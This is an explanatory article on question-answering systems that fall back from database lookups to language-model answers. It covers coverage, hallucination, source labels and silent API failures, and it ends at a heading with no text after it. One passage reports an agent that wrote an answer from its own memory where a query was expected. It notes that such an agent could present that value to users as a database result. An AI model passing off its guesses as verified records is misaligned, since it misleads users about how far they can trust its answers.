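# Falling back from database answers to language-model answers in question answering

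## Database answers, language-model answers and the fallback between them

Question answering is the field of computing that builds systems to answer ordinary-language questions directly instead of returning a list of documents. The answer can come from a structured source, meaning a database whose entries people can inspect, or from a language model, a program that produces text after training on very large amounts of it. Some systems look in the database first and, if the lookup fails, let the language model answer from what it learned in training. This *fallback* raises the system's *coverage*, the share of questions it answers, but it also produces answers that no database record supports, some of which are wrong.

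### One question, two routes

To answer "Where was Marie Curie born?" from a database, a system needs one that holds the fact. A common kind is the *knowledge graph*, which stores each fact as a statement with a subject, a relation and an object. Wikidata, the free database that volunteers edit alongside Wikipedia, is the best-known public example. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) includes a sample record for Curie in Wikidata's style, with entries including her birthplace, Warsaw, and her birth year, 1867.

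To reach that record the system has to turn the question into a formal query. It begins with *entity linking*, which matches the words "Marie Curie" to one entry in the database. Names make this harder than it sounds. "Lincoln" in Wikidata can be a president, a car brand, a sparrow, an aircraft or any of many cities, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less*, point out. A *semantic parser*, a program that translates ordinary language into a database query, then writes the query itself. Wikidata takes queries in a language called SPARQL, and the one for Curie is short:

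`SELECT ?place WHERE { wd:Q7186 wdt:P19 ?place }`

Q7186 is Wikidata's identifier for Curie, P19 is its identifier for place of birth, and `?place` marks the blank to fill. The database engine looks for a statement that fits the pattern and returns its object, Warsaw. Company databases more often consist of tables, and the usual query language for those is SQL: `SELECT birthplace FROM people WHERE name = 'Marie Curie'`. Library Carpentry's training course *What is Wikidata?* explains that a knowledge graph also amounts to a table, with only three columns. With either language, anyone who wants to check the answer can look at the query and the record.

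When the language model answers, there is no record to check. Training adjusts the model's weights, billions of numbers, until its output resembles the training text. Given the question about Curie, the model computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, and "Warsaw" is by far the most likely. What a model can state this way, without being given a source, is called its *parametric knowledge*, because the weights are also called parameters. Curie's birthplace appears in so many texts that the answer is almost certain to be right. For an obscure fact, the model still produces a fluent sentence, even if the training text did not establish the answer.

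A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Xu and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. Asked where the name Melbourne comes from, it gave a Latin word, "melburnum", with a translation. The city is actually named after William Lamb, 2nd Viscount Melbourne. The wrong answer was as specific and confident as a correct one, so a reader could not have spotted the error from the wording.

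A system can also tell the user that it has no answer, which is called *abstention*. When a lookup fails, the designer has to choose between abstaining and falling back.

### What "verified" means

A *verified answer* is one that the system computed from a record the user can inspect. It is traceable, but it can still be wrong if the record is wrong or the query does not match what the user meant.

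Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, compared answers from Wikipedia's tables with answers from Wikidata. For Dakar's elevation, they found 22 metres in Wikipedia and 10 metres in Wikidata. A user could trace either figure to its entry. The two may refer to different spots in the city, but a user can't tell that from the number alone. Wikidata's *Verifiability*, a proposed guideline for the site's editors, describes Wikidata as a collection of references to knowledge, not a store of facts about the world. Xu and colleagues instead assume for their purposes that Wikidata is correct. This is convenient for an experiment, but their advice that users can fully trust answers drawn from it is too strong.

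Records can also mislead by omission. The sample record for Curie lists her Polish citizenship but not her Russian or French citizenship, and it leaves out her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A system that used this record to answer "Which countries was Marie Curie a citizen of?" would return an answer that is true and traceable but incomplete.

A statement can be true even if no source for it can be found. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) tested this in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, using knowledge graphs from which experimenters had deleted facts at random. Language models filled the gaps, and the researchers marked an answer correct if it matched the deleted fact. They then searched a body of text for a passage supporting each answer. Even after an exhaustive search, between 76% and 96% of the correct answers had no supporting passage. Many facts in such databases never appear in a single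 passage that names both the subject and the object. The study measures agreement with the original graph, which is not the same as truth. Still, it is good evidence that a system that discards every statement it cannot trace to a source will discard many correct ones.

### Why databases leave questions unanswered

Curie is an easy case because her record has been filled in for years. Most people in Wikidata have much thinner records. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined a copy of the database from 6 August 2026 that held 6.5 million people. It had no birthplace statement for 63.9% of them and a citizenship statement for only 38.3%. The query above, correctly rewritten for a person picked at random, would usually return nothing. The failure rate in actual use should be lower, because users ask about famous people far more often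 than about obscure ones.

Coverage also varies by language. Every person in Kronk's data had a name in English, but only 18.2% had one in Hindi and 5.1% in Swahili. An entity linker that matches names in the user's own language would have few names to match against in Hindi or Swahili.

Razniewski and colleagues trace such gaps partly to the sources used to build databases, which are themselves incomplete and sometimes exist only on paper or behind search forms. In addition, programs that extract facts from text miss many of them, and volunteers have limited time. The survey also distinguishes databases by what a missing entry means. In a company's staff database, which should list every employee, a missing name means that the person does not work there. Logicians call this the *closed-world assumption*. Wikidata uses the *open-world assumption*, under which a missing statement means only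 that the answer is unknown. An empty result from the staff database may therefore be the correct answer, and a language model should not be used to replace it, whereas an empty result from Wikidata leaves the question open.

Even a well-stocked database fails on some questions, and Wei and colleagues sort the failures by what is missing:

- **A statement.** Wikidata had entries for the television series *Decoupled* and for its director, Hardik Mehta, but nothing linking the two.
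- **An entry.** It had none for Angie Barker, a member of a college sports hall of fame, so it could not help with a question about where her university is.
- **A field.** It could mark a 2012 Olympic sprint result as belonging to a semi-final, but not to which semi-final.

Some questions gave the parser nothing to look up. For example, "Who is their current manufacturer of their uniform kits?" does not identify who "their" refers to.

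Together, these failures can leave many questions unanswered. Wei and colleagues put 2,870 questions to Wikidata through a system in which a language model writes the SPARQL. All the questions had answers somewhere on Wikipedia. With the largest of the three models they tried, 79.5% of the questions led to a query that ran, and 63.7% of those queries returned a value, so about half the questions produced any value, right or wrong. This figure is a poor guide to what ordinary users would encounter, because some of the questions came from templates and are phrased in ways no person would use.

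### Aranea and Watson

Designers added a second method to database lookup long before language models could serve as one. *Question Answering from the Web Using Knowledge Annotation and Knowledge Mining Techniques* (Lin and Katz, 2003) explained why, using test questions from TREC, an annual American competition for search and question-answering systems. Twenty types of question covered over 20% of one year's questions and 40% of the next year's. A type such as "What is the population of x?" is worth connecting to a database because the same work covers every country. The rest formed a long tail of questions, almost all unique, such as "What format was VHS's main competition?", for which nobody builds a database field.

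Lin and Katz's system, Aranea, sent each question to two components. The database component held 28 hand-written patterns connected to seven sources. For example, it turned "When was x born?" into a request to biography.com for the birth date of x, which is how Aranea found Gerald Ford's birthday. The web-mining component sent the question to Google in several forms, collected short extracts from the results, and counted the words and phrases in them. It used frequency as a proxy for correctness, and Lin and Katz admit that the results were occasionally comical. It also tended to overlook small words that matter. When asked for the second man on the moon, Aranea might reply "Neil Armstrong".

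The results from the 2002 competition already show the bargain that fallback offers.

| Aranea, 500 questions | Questions | Right | Inexact | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database component | 42 | 30 (71.4%) | 2 | 10 |
| Web-mining component | 458 | 153 (33.4%) | 43 | 262 |
| Both together | 500 | 183 (36.6%) | 45 | 272 |

Using only its database, Aranea would have answered 8.4% of the questions, most of them correctly. Adding web mining let it answer every question and produced six times as many right answers, but also 262 more wrong ones. The accuracy of the two components can't be compared fairly, because the database handled the common, predictable questions and web mining handled the hard ones.

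The table also leaves out the penalty for answers without a supporting news article, which TREC's judges required but Lin and Katz did not when they rescored the results. *Extracting Answers from the Web Using Knowledge Annotation and Knowledge Mining Techniques* (Lin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2002) reports the official scoring in full. Only 22 or 23 of the 42 database answers counted as right, depending on how the system searched for the article. Most of the difference between the two scorings came from answers for which Aranea had not found a supporting article.

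TREC also asked entrants that year to sort their answers from most to least certain. The Aranea team was short of time, so it used an answer's source as a crude measure of certainty, ranking database answers above web answers within each type of question.

IBM's Watson, built to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, answered only if its confidence in its best candidate answer cleared a threshold. A wrong answer on the show costs money, so a player gains by staying silent when unsure. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how the system generated hundreds of candidate answers to a clue, scored each against many kinds of evidence, and combined each candidate's scores into one estimate of confidence.

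How much a threshold helps depends on how good the confidence estimate is. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary systems that would each get 40% of all questions right. Suppose each answers only the 50 questions in every 100 that it is most confident about. If the estimate is perfect, those 50 include all 40 that the system would get right, so 80% of its answers are right. If the estimate is worthless, the share stays at 40% however few questions the system attempts. By 2010 Watson was attempting 70% of clues and getting about 85% of those right. In January 2011 it beat two human champions in a match that was televised a month later (Ferrucci 2013).

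Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues, because the questions were so broad. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the relations that a database might cover were spread so thinly that reliably detecting even the most frequent ones would have helped with at most about a quarter of the clues. In an earlier trial, IBM's team had compared a system that used only text search with one that used only structured data. Text search did better when the systems had to answer every clue. The structured system's confidence was more reliable when it found a match, but its performance dropped quickly as it attempted more clues. Watson also used databases to check answers from other sources. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, dates in the database ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, but not Cervantes.

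### When the model runs the lookup

A language model can now do what web mining did for Aranea, with far less effort from the designer. Early systems that used a language model this way always tried the database first. In WikiSP, a 2023 system by Xu and colleagues, software outside the model passed the question to GPT-3 if the database returned nothing.

In the newer form, the model runs the lookup itself. It works as an *agent*, meaning that it chooses each action based on the results of the last one, and the database is one of the tools it can call. In the system that Wei and colleagues used to query Wikidata, for example, the model searches for identifiers, runs trial queries, reads the results and then writes a final query. If a call fails, the model may rephrase it, try another source, abstain or answer from parametric knowledge. The model chooses among these options unless the designer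 has set a rule for failed calls.

Kang and colleagues compared two rules for this fallback. Their agents moved through a knowledge graph one link at a time until they reached a missing link. Generate-on-Graph then has the model supply the missing fact from memory and continue. TGComplete, their own method, searches for supporting text and leaves the gap open if it finds too little. Only 15–21% of the links TGComplete accepted matched the deleted originals, compared with only 3–14% for Generate-on-Graph. However, 24–50% of the links TGComplete rejected were correct. The methods showed no detectable difference in accuracy on the final questions, largely because most correct answers did not depend on the filled-in links.

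An agent can also answer from the model's own knowledge instead of the database when nobody designed it to. Wei and colleagues examined five queries that had failed to run. Two had timed out, two needed entries that Wikidata lacked, and in the fifth the model had written an answer from parametric knowledge instead of a query. Their software runs every query itself, so the substitution showed up as an error. An agent that writes directly to the user may lack this check, and the model can then present its own value as a database result.

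## How a database-first system passes a question to a language model

WikiSP, an early and simple system from Stanford, turned to GPT-3 when Wikidata returned nothing. Each step is a separate program, so it is easy to see where a question leaves the database. Xu and colleagues also sorted the questions WikiSP got wrong by type of error. For several of these types, the question never reaches GPT-3 unless the user steps in.

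### WikiSP step by step

A question goes first to an entity linker called ReFinED. For "What car models does GM make?" the standard version of ReFinED returns General Motors (Q81965). It misses "car models" because entity linkers look for the names of particular things, whereas Wikidata also gives identifiers to general terms such as "country" and "automobile model". Xu and colleagues trained ReFinED further to recognize such terms. When they used the retrained version to prepare the parser's training data, it still missed a needed entity in 137 cases and added an unneeded one in 215.

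The question and the linker's results then go to the semantic parser, a version of Meta's LLaMA language model with 7 billion parameters. The team *fine-tuned* it, meaning that they continued its training on examples of the task, in this case 2,431 questions with their correct queries. Wikidata has about 3,000 properties that are useful for answering questions, each with a number that a language model has little chance of remembering. The parser therefore writes a modified SPARQL with readable names. The line that restricts the answer to things made by General Motors changes from

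`?x wdt:P176 wd:Q81965`

to

`?x wdt:manufacturer wd:Q81965`

If the linker misses an entity, the parser can copy the user's words into the query. Software then searches Wikidata for those words and takes the most popular match. With all three aids, the parser got 75.6% of the development questions exactly right. Accuracy fell to 73.6% with numbers instead of names, 73.3% without the copied words, and 66.5% without the entity linker.

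The system runs the finished query on the live Wikidata. If the query returns a result, the user sees it along with the system's interpretation of the question. If the query returns nothing, the system sends the question to GPT-3 and introduces the reply with "GPT-3 guesses that". This phrase is a *source label*, which shows the user whether an answer came from the database or the model. A system's *trigger* is the condition that makes it switch from the database to the model. WikiSP's automatic trigger is a missing result, but other systems use different ones.

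The user can also ask for the guess. Xu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks where the film *A Bronx Tale* is set. The linker finds the right film, but the parser picks the property "filming location" instead of "narrative location". Wikidata has a filming location and returns it, so the trigger does not fire. The user notices the wrong property, gives the answer a thumbs-down and gets GPT-3's guess. This works only if the user reads the property name and realises that a film may be shot somewhere other than where it is set.

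### How the pair performed

The main test used WikiWebQuestions, a set of real questions collected through Google's search suggestions. The team scored GPT-3 alone and then with the parser on the set's 454 development questions, which developers can consult while improving a system. They did the same with QALD-7, a set of 50 harder questions that people wrote by hand.

| Share of all questions | WikiWebQuestions, development set | QALD-7 |
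|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3 alone:** correct | 66.4% | 62% |
| incomplete | 26.5% | 20% |
| wrong | 7.1% | 18% |
| **WikiSP with GPT-3:** correct from the database | 75.6% | 38% |
| correct guess | 15.2% | 34% |
| incomplete guess | 5.5% | 16% |
| wrong guess | 3.7% | 12% |

Xu and colleagues report useful answers to 96% of questions in the development set, counting incomplete answers as useful. They emphasize most the fall in wrong answers, from 7.1% to 3.7%, but incomplete answers fell much more, from 26.5% to 5.5%. When asked what Obama has a degree in, for example, GPT-3 named political science but left out law. A correct database query returns every matching entry, so it leaves out an answer only if the database lacks it.

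On QALD-7, GPT-3 alone got 62% of the questions fully right, while the parser alone got only 38%. Most of the questions need several properties in one query, and the set's 100 training examples were much simpler. Together they got 72% fully right, but nearly half of those correct answers were guesses.

The system may well do worse in ordinary use than on the development set. On the 1,431 held-out test questions, the parser got 65.5% exactly right, ten percentage points lower than on the development set, and Xu and colleagues did not report how GPT-3 did on the rest. They also built the question set by adapting an older one and dropped questions that Wikidata could not answer, such as those about countries' trade partners. Such questions are an obvious reason to fall back in real use. GPT-3's published guesses therefore come from popular questions that the database could have answered with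 a better query, and its accuracy on facts that Wikidata lacks could be quite different.

Newer models have changed the parser less than one might expect. Walter and Bast (2026), in *GRISP*, retrained WikiSP on Qwen2.5 7B, a later model of the same size as the original LLaMA. They report *F1*, a score that gives partial credit for incomplete lists. It combines precision, the share of returned items that are right, with recall, the share of right items that were returned:

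F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Obama answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is about 0.67. The retrained WikiSP scored 72.6 out of 100 on the test questions and the original scored 71.9, although the two teams' scoring rules differ slightly.

### The errors that never reach GPT-3

The parser failed on 111 of the 454 development questions. Xu and colleagues examined these failures and reported the share of each kind.

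| Kind of failure | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing entity | 39 | No entry found for "allied invasion of France" |
| Wrong property | 19 | Martin Luther King's occupation instead of his movement |
| Reasonable answer that differs from the reference | 13 | Boudicca's occupation instead of the position she held |
| Reasonable query, no result | 7 | Patrick Henry's residence, which Wikidata lacks |
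| Extra items in the answer | 6 | Neighbours of Egypt that are not countries |
| Other | 27 | |

The figure of 3.7% wrong guesses assumes that GPT-3 answers all 111 questions, but the automatic trigger sends it only those for which the database returned no result. Seven questions certainly returned none, as did some of the entity failures. At least 19 others certainly returned something: the 13 with a different but reasonable answer and the six with extra items. Most of the wrong-property queries probably did too, since Wikidata lists an occupation for King. The published analysis does not give the full split between questions with and without results.

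The system shows a wrong database result without the words "GPT-3 guesses that", so it appears to the user as a database answer. To reach 3.7%, users would have to reject every such answer, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether they do. They also say users can have full confidence in the database answers, which makes rejection less likely. The figure also has a small error in the other direction, because some of the 13 reasonable answers are fine as they are and users would have no reason to replace them.

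A fallback triggered only by missing results can miss many wrong or incomplete answers. In *KG2Code*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write SPARQL as a baseline for their own method. On the WikiWebQuestions test set, 28.7% of questions got no answer, 39.1% got an exactly right one, and the remaining 32% got a wrong or incomplete one. Such a trigger would have caught slightly less than half of the parser's failures. On LC-QuAD 2.0, which has more complicated questions, 61.8% got no answer and about 20% got one that did not match, so the trigger would have caught three-quarters. The share it catches clearly depends on the questions. The baseline is also much weaker than WikiSP, so its rates should not be applied directly to WikiSP.

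### Trying again before falling back

A system can respond to an empty result by writing a better query. GRISP does this by starting from a draft query with plain words in place of all the identifiers. For "Where was the director of Pulp Fiction born?", the placeholders are "Pulp Fiction", "director" and "place of birth". The program replaces them with identifiers one at a time. After identifying the 1994 film, it looks up the film's properties in Wikidata, and the model chooses from those. If the model finds no suitable option, or the finished query returns nothing, the program goes back a step and tries the next candidate. It eventually returns Knoxville, where Quentin Tarantino was born.

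With the same base model, GRISP scored an F1 of 80.3 on the WikiWebQuestions test set against WikiSP's 72.6, but took 3.5 seconds per question instead of 0.7. A system that falls back to a language model would probably do so less often with GRISP than with WikiSP. The drawback of the rule is that it treats every empty result as a mistake, including one that correctly reflects a gap in the database. For example, the database has no residence for Patrick Henry, and a program that keeps looking until it finds something may return a related fact instead. The reference answer in WikiWebQuestions makes the same substitution, giving his place of birth as the answer to where he lived.

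KG2Code uses Python instead of SPARQL. It writes out up to 100 relevant facts from the knowledge graph as Python code, and the language model continues the program with instructions that compute the answer, adding comments between them that state what each step should produce. The system runs the program and uses its output. If the program crashes, the system takes the answer from the model's last comment. This is only a partial fallback because the model still has the database facts in its input, but the answer no longer comes from running the program.

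Wu and colleagues measured the system with and without this second source of answers, again using Llama 3.1 8B.

| | WikiWebQuestions | LC-QuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No answer, program output only | 10.3% | 17.6% |
| No answer, with comments as backup | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Exactly right, program output only | 60.5% | 65.1% |
| Exactly right, with comments as backup | 64.1% | 74.8% |

On WikiWebQuestions, the comments supplied answers to another 8.8% of the questions and raised the share of exactly right answers by 3.6 percentage points. About 40% of the added answers were therefore exactly right, compared with about 67% of the answers that came from running the program. On LC-QuAD 2.0, the figures were 61% for the added answers and 79% for the program's answers. The backup was clearly worth having if a user can tolerate less reliable answers, but those answers clearly needed a label. Wu and colleagues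 also made the lookup easier than it would be in practice, because they used the correct query to select each question's facts, whereas a deployed system would sometimes give the model the wrong facts.

### CCoR and its two layers

A database can answer one part of a long question and fail on another. CCoR, a system presented in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026), keeps the part that worked. The paper's running example is "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best Actor Oscar?"

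CCoR starts at the Oscar and looks for a chain of relations that leads to the answer. At each step it retrieves the relations available in the graph, and a language model picks the most promising ones. Here the chain runs from the award to its winners, and then to the directors they worked with, which produces a list of candidates. CCoR then looks for a second chain, from each director to a nationality, to check the remaining condition. When both chains are complete, it combines them in one SPARQL query, so the graph's data determines which directors are American.

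If the nationality chain fails, CCoR gives the language model the list of directors from the graph and asks it to filter them by nationality from memory. Liu and colleagues give the example of Tom Hooper, a British director whom a model might mistake for an American. If CCoR cannot build the chain to the directors, the model answers the whole question from memory. CCoR logs which layer it used and what caused the switch, which WikiSP's design does not do.

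The researchers use this log to calculate how much of the system's output depends on the graph. An answer scores 1 if it comes entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the model filtered the candidates, and 0 if the model answered alone. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, answers averaged 0.904 on WebQuestionsSP, where most questions are fairly simple, and 0.691 on ComplexWebQuestions, where most include a condition like the directors' nationality.

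Liu and colleagues do not report how often each layer fired, but the average sets limits. Let *f* be the share of questions for which the model filtered candidates and *m* the share it answered from memory. Every filtered answer lowers the average by half a point and every memory answer by a full point, so on ComplexWebQuestions

½*f* + *m* = 1 − 0.691 = 0.309

The fallback rate lies between 31% of questions, if all the fallbacks were memory answers, and 62%, if all were filtering. On WebQuestionsSP, it lies between 10% and 19%. The logs must contain the exact numbers. The rate also depends on the model. On 500 questions with conditions, switching from GPT-4.1 mini to the newer GPT-5.4 mini raised the average from 0.619 to 0.773, which means the stronger model completed more chains and fell back less.

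The paper also doesn't report the accuracy of each layer, though its other results give some indication. When GPT-4.1 mini answered all of ComplexWebQuestions from memory, reasoning step by step, its F1 was 35.2, compared with 57.8 for the whole system. The questions the graph search can't answer are probably harder than average, so the memory answers within CCoR may well score below 35.2. Filtering looks more useful. In a reduced version of CCoR, with no nationality-style chains and no way to undo a wrong step, removing the model's filtering lowered F1 from 50.0 to 42.8. Some of the model's judgements will be wrong, but filtering still improved the overall results on these questions.

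An answer gets the full score of 1 if it comes from the graph, even if the chain of relations was wrong. In WikiSP's terms, the filming location of *A Bronx Tale* would score 1.

In one of the paper's cases, the question is which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. Two older graph-search systems made 32 and 30 calls to the language model, then stopped searching and fell back on the model's memory, answering "University of Washington". The reference answer is Washington Huskies football. The fallback answer names the right university but not the team, so a reader could easily accept it. CCoR found eight candidate teams, checked their fight songs in the graph and reached the reference answer in six calls.

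### FactFinder explains why it has no answer

In medicine, a plausible guess can do more harm than no answer. FactFinder therefore gives no answer when its database cannot supply one. Steinigen, Teucher and colleagues built the system at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the drug company Bayer, and describe it in *Fact Finder* (2026). Its database, PrimeKG, is a medical knowledge graph that covers 17,080 diseases and their links to drugs, genes and symptoms. A typical question is "Which drugs against epilepsy should not be used by patients with hypertension?"

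A language model receives a list of the types of entry and relation in the graph and writes the query. If the question can't be expressed with those types, the model returns an error marker and a short explanation. The software recognises the marker and shows the explanation to the user. This check happens before any lookup, but it can only detect that a type of fact is missing. If the graph has a relation for side effects but lacks the side effects of one drug, a query about that drug still runs.

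The query results then go to a second model call, which is instructed to write the reply using only the information from the graph. At this step, FactFinder can detect a result that does not fit the question, a check that WikiSP leaves to the user. To test this, the team deliberately ran the wrong query for each of 69 questions. GPT-4o declined to answer 65 times, hedged once and gave a full answer three times. GPT-4 Turbo declined 63 times, hedged once and gave a full answer five times.

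The full answers came mostly from questions whose result was a number, a yes or no, or a long list. A model would understandably struggle with a bare number, which doesn't show what the query counted. The other results in this test had little to do with the questions. A near miss, such as a filming location in place of a setting, would be harder to catch, so a refusal rate above 90% is probably at the high end of what to expect.

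The second call can also damage a good result by adding or omitting facts. The team compared the call's replies with what the graph had returned and found that 89% added no facts, but only 80% included every fact from the graph.

FactFinder's interface can show the database answer alongside one that a language model gives without the graph, but the model's answer never replaces the database answer. Steinigen and colleagues had another language model judge the two, and it rated the graph-based answer more correct in 94% of cases. But they defined a correct answer as one that includes only facts from the graph's results, so a true statement from the model's memory would count against the model's answer. This makes the comparison a poor guide to which answer a doctor should believe.

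### Queries with a column from the model

WikiSP, KG2Code and CCoR turn to the model for an answer after some part of the lookup has failed. A designer who knows in advance that the database lacks a certain kind of fact can write the model into the query. Zhao, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2024), in *Hybrid Querying Over Relational Databases and Large Language Models*, give the example of a table that lists superheroes' names but not their publishers. To find the Marvel heroes in it, the system asks a language model for each hero's publisher and stores the replies in a new table, `llm`. An SQL query then joins the two:

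`SELECT hero_name FROM superhero JOIN llm USING (hero_name) WHERE publisher = 'Marvel'`

To measure how well this works, Zhao and colleagues deleted 47 columns from four databases, on superheroes, Formula One, European football and Californian schools. They wrote queries for 120 questions that needed the missing data and compared the results with those from the original databases. GPT-4 Turbo, given five worked examples in its instructions, scored 48.2% on the accuracy of the values it filled in, and 40.0% of the queries returned exactly the right result. These figures don't reflect parser errors, because people wrote the queries. The scoring counted a correct value as wrong if it was in a different format.

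A wrong value does not always change the result. The school questions scored among the highest, and many asked only for the top few schools. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model knew the best schools and could be wrong about the average ones without affecting the answer. The same stored column might produce a wrong answer to another question. Storing the model's values lets later queries reuse them without calling the model again, but it also puts them in an ordinary table, where those queries can treat them as if they were records.

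The models in that study are old now. *GenSPARQL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to knowledge graphs, using small, recent models and without storing the generated values in the graph. Its example is a graph of the 2026 football World Cup, built from Wikidata without the players' positions, so an ordinary query for the positions of Argentina's players returns nothing. GenSPARQL extends the query language with an instruction that sends the model a prompt such as "Position of Lionel Messi?" and puts its reply, "Forward", into the results. The program applies the query's other conditions first, so it calls the model only for Argentina's 26 players rather than all 1,248 in the graph.

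The researchers tested three downloadable models with between 7 and 30 billion parameters and checked their answers against Wikidata. The models gave the right position for 55–59% of the players they answered for. There were four possible positions, and answering "midfielder" for every player would have been right 33% of the time. For the birth years of Nobel laureates, which the researchers had also removed, accuracy was 69–90%. Laureates are on average much better documented than the squad players of 48 national teams, which may account for much of the gap.

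The prompts allowed a model to return an empty list if it had no answer. Qwen3-8B did so for a quarter of the players, while the other two models answered for nearly all of them. Qwen3-8B still had the lowest accuracy of the three on the positions it gave, at 54.7%, so it evidently did not return empty lists only for players it was likely to get wrong.

When the model supplies the name of a person or place, GenSPARQL must link it to an entry in the graph. It compares the name with the entries' labels and accepts a match if the similarity is above a set threshold. Comparing whole words fails to match "Emiliano Martinez" with "Emiliano Martínez", because the accent makes the surnames different words. Comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, can still match such variants. At the default threshold of 0.85, this method linked 83% of the names that had an entry,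 with one false match. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 added only errors in the list of national teams, including a link from Australia to the USA.

When the model's answer matches a Wikidata entity, it receives that entity's identifier. The identifier shows that the entity exists in the graph, but the claim about it still comes from the model. Wu, Wang and colleagues leave open how to measure the uncertainty of answers from the model and carry it through the rest of a query.

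## How a database answer can be wrong without looking wrong

WikiSP's automatic fallback misses every failure in which the database returns something. An empty result can mislead too, because sometimes nothing is the right answer. A system that decides when to fall back has to tell four cases apart:

- **Nothing exists.** A user asks for last year's fatal crashes in a quiet county, and there were none.
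- **The database lacks the fact.** Wikidata has an entry for the novel *Writers & Lovers* but no statement of its publisher.
- **The database misunderstands the query.** A user asks for vice presidents, and a service that knows them only as "vp" finds nobody.
- **The query answers a different question.** A user asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, and the query also counts kindergarten.

If there were no crashes, the system should report zero. If the publisher is missing, the system can fall back to the language model or abstain. If the service did not recognise "vice president", the system should rephrase the query, because the database holds the answer. The kindergarten query also needs rewriting, but it returns an ordinary-looking result, so nothing prompts the system to try again.

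### Reading an empty result

Razniewski and colleagues use the question "Was Marie Curie an Australian citizen?" Her database record doesn't list Australian citizenship. Under the closed-world assumption the answer is "no", and under the open-world assumption it is "unknown". A system that applies the open-world assumption strictly can never answer "no". *Machine Knowledge* (2020) allows an exception when other facts rule the statement out. For example, a database with no statement linking Bob Dylan to the anthem of Vanuatu can still support a "no" if it names a different composer.

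Both readings assume that the query was right, but queries are often wrong. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) describes this problem in a system that answers questions about road crashes. If the model spells a county's name differently from the database, or looks for the wrong code in a yes/no field, the query can still run and return zero, just as it would for a county without crashes.

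A difference in capitalization can make a query return nothing. WikiSQL is a large set of questions paired with SQL queries, and *LLMSQL* (2025) reports that 49.25% of the queries returned nothing. One of them looked for "Butler CC (KS)" where the question had "butler CC (ks)". Copying the question's capitalization into the queries fixed fewer than half of the empty results, so there were other causes.

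Wei and colleagues concluded that the outcome of a query is not enough to tell whether Wikidata lacks a fact or the model misread the question. A model may report that a fact is missing when it has looked up the wrong entry. A system that falls back to a language model whenever a query returns nothing will therefore sometimes replace a fact that the database holds with a guess.

### SilentProbe's three-call test

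Agents usually reach a database through an *API*, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how commercial APIs respond to the mistakes a language model is likely to make. It begins with four calls to a people-search service.

| Seniority | Company size | Records returned |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
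| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | not given | 160,884 |

The service expects a comma in the range, so `51,200` means 51 to 200 employees. All four calls returned status 200, the web's standard code for success, with no error message. Two of them were *silent failures*, lookups that go wrong but report success. In one, the service did not recognise `vice_president` and returned nothing. In the other, it ignored the range with a hyphen and returned exactly as many records as it did with no range. The ignored range is more dangerous because 160,884 records look like a good result, even though most are for companies of the wrong size.

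No single response shows that anything is wrong, so the test compares three calls that differ in only one setting. Call C leaves the setting out, call A gives it a valid value, and call B gives it an altered value. The program records a signature for each response, written *s* below, which consists of the number of results and the identities of the first five. It then classifies call B:

- The service rejects B: an honest error.
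- *s*(B) = *s*(A): the service understood the altered value.
- B is empty and A is not: a silent empty result.
- *s*(B) = *s*(C): the service silently dropped the setting.
- Anything else: the service silently read the value as something different.

For the company-size range, A returns 28,417 records while B and C both return 160,884, so the service dropped the setting.

Li and colleagues generated the altered values automatically, for example by substituting synonyms, changing capitals or punctuation, or using the wrong type of value. They ran call C twice to check that the results were stable, and repeated calls that appeared to be rejected in case the service was only limiting the rate of requests. They excluded any setting for which a valid value made no difference to the results, since the test could not show whether the service had ignored it. This left 219 altered calls to services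 from 27 vendors.

The result depended on how the API's publisher had stated the limits on a setting. An API's *schema*, its machine-readable description, can list the accepted values or give a required format, so software can check a request against it. Often, though, the limits appear only in prose written for human readers. Excluding altered values that the services still interpreted correctly, requests returned an error in all 111 cases where the limits were machine-checkable, but failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where the limits were stated only in prose.

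The researchers reached the vendors through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' APIs through a single account. Monid's software checks each request against the schema before passing it on, and 110 of the 111 errors came from that software. The perfect score therefore shows that such a check works, but it is little evidence of whether vendors enforce their own schemas when an agent calls them directly. All four researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. They argue that the findings reflect badly on the vendors rather than well on Monid, but a result that depends so heavily on Monid's checks does reflect well on its service.

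Monid's error messages were also more useful because they named the faulty setting and listed its accepted values, which an agent can use to correct its request. The vendors' own messages indicated only that the input was invalid, so an agent has to guess what to change.

The team examined 2,501 public API descriptions with 721,320 settings to see how common the underlying problem is. Only 15.2% of the settings had any machine-checkable limit, and 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one limit only in prose. The problem behind `vice_president`, where a list of accepted terms appears only in prose, affected 0.3% of settings, compared with 2.4% on Monid, so it is probably rarer across public APIs than the examples suggest.

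### What agents did with the empty results

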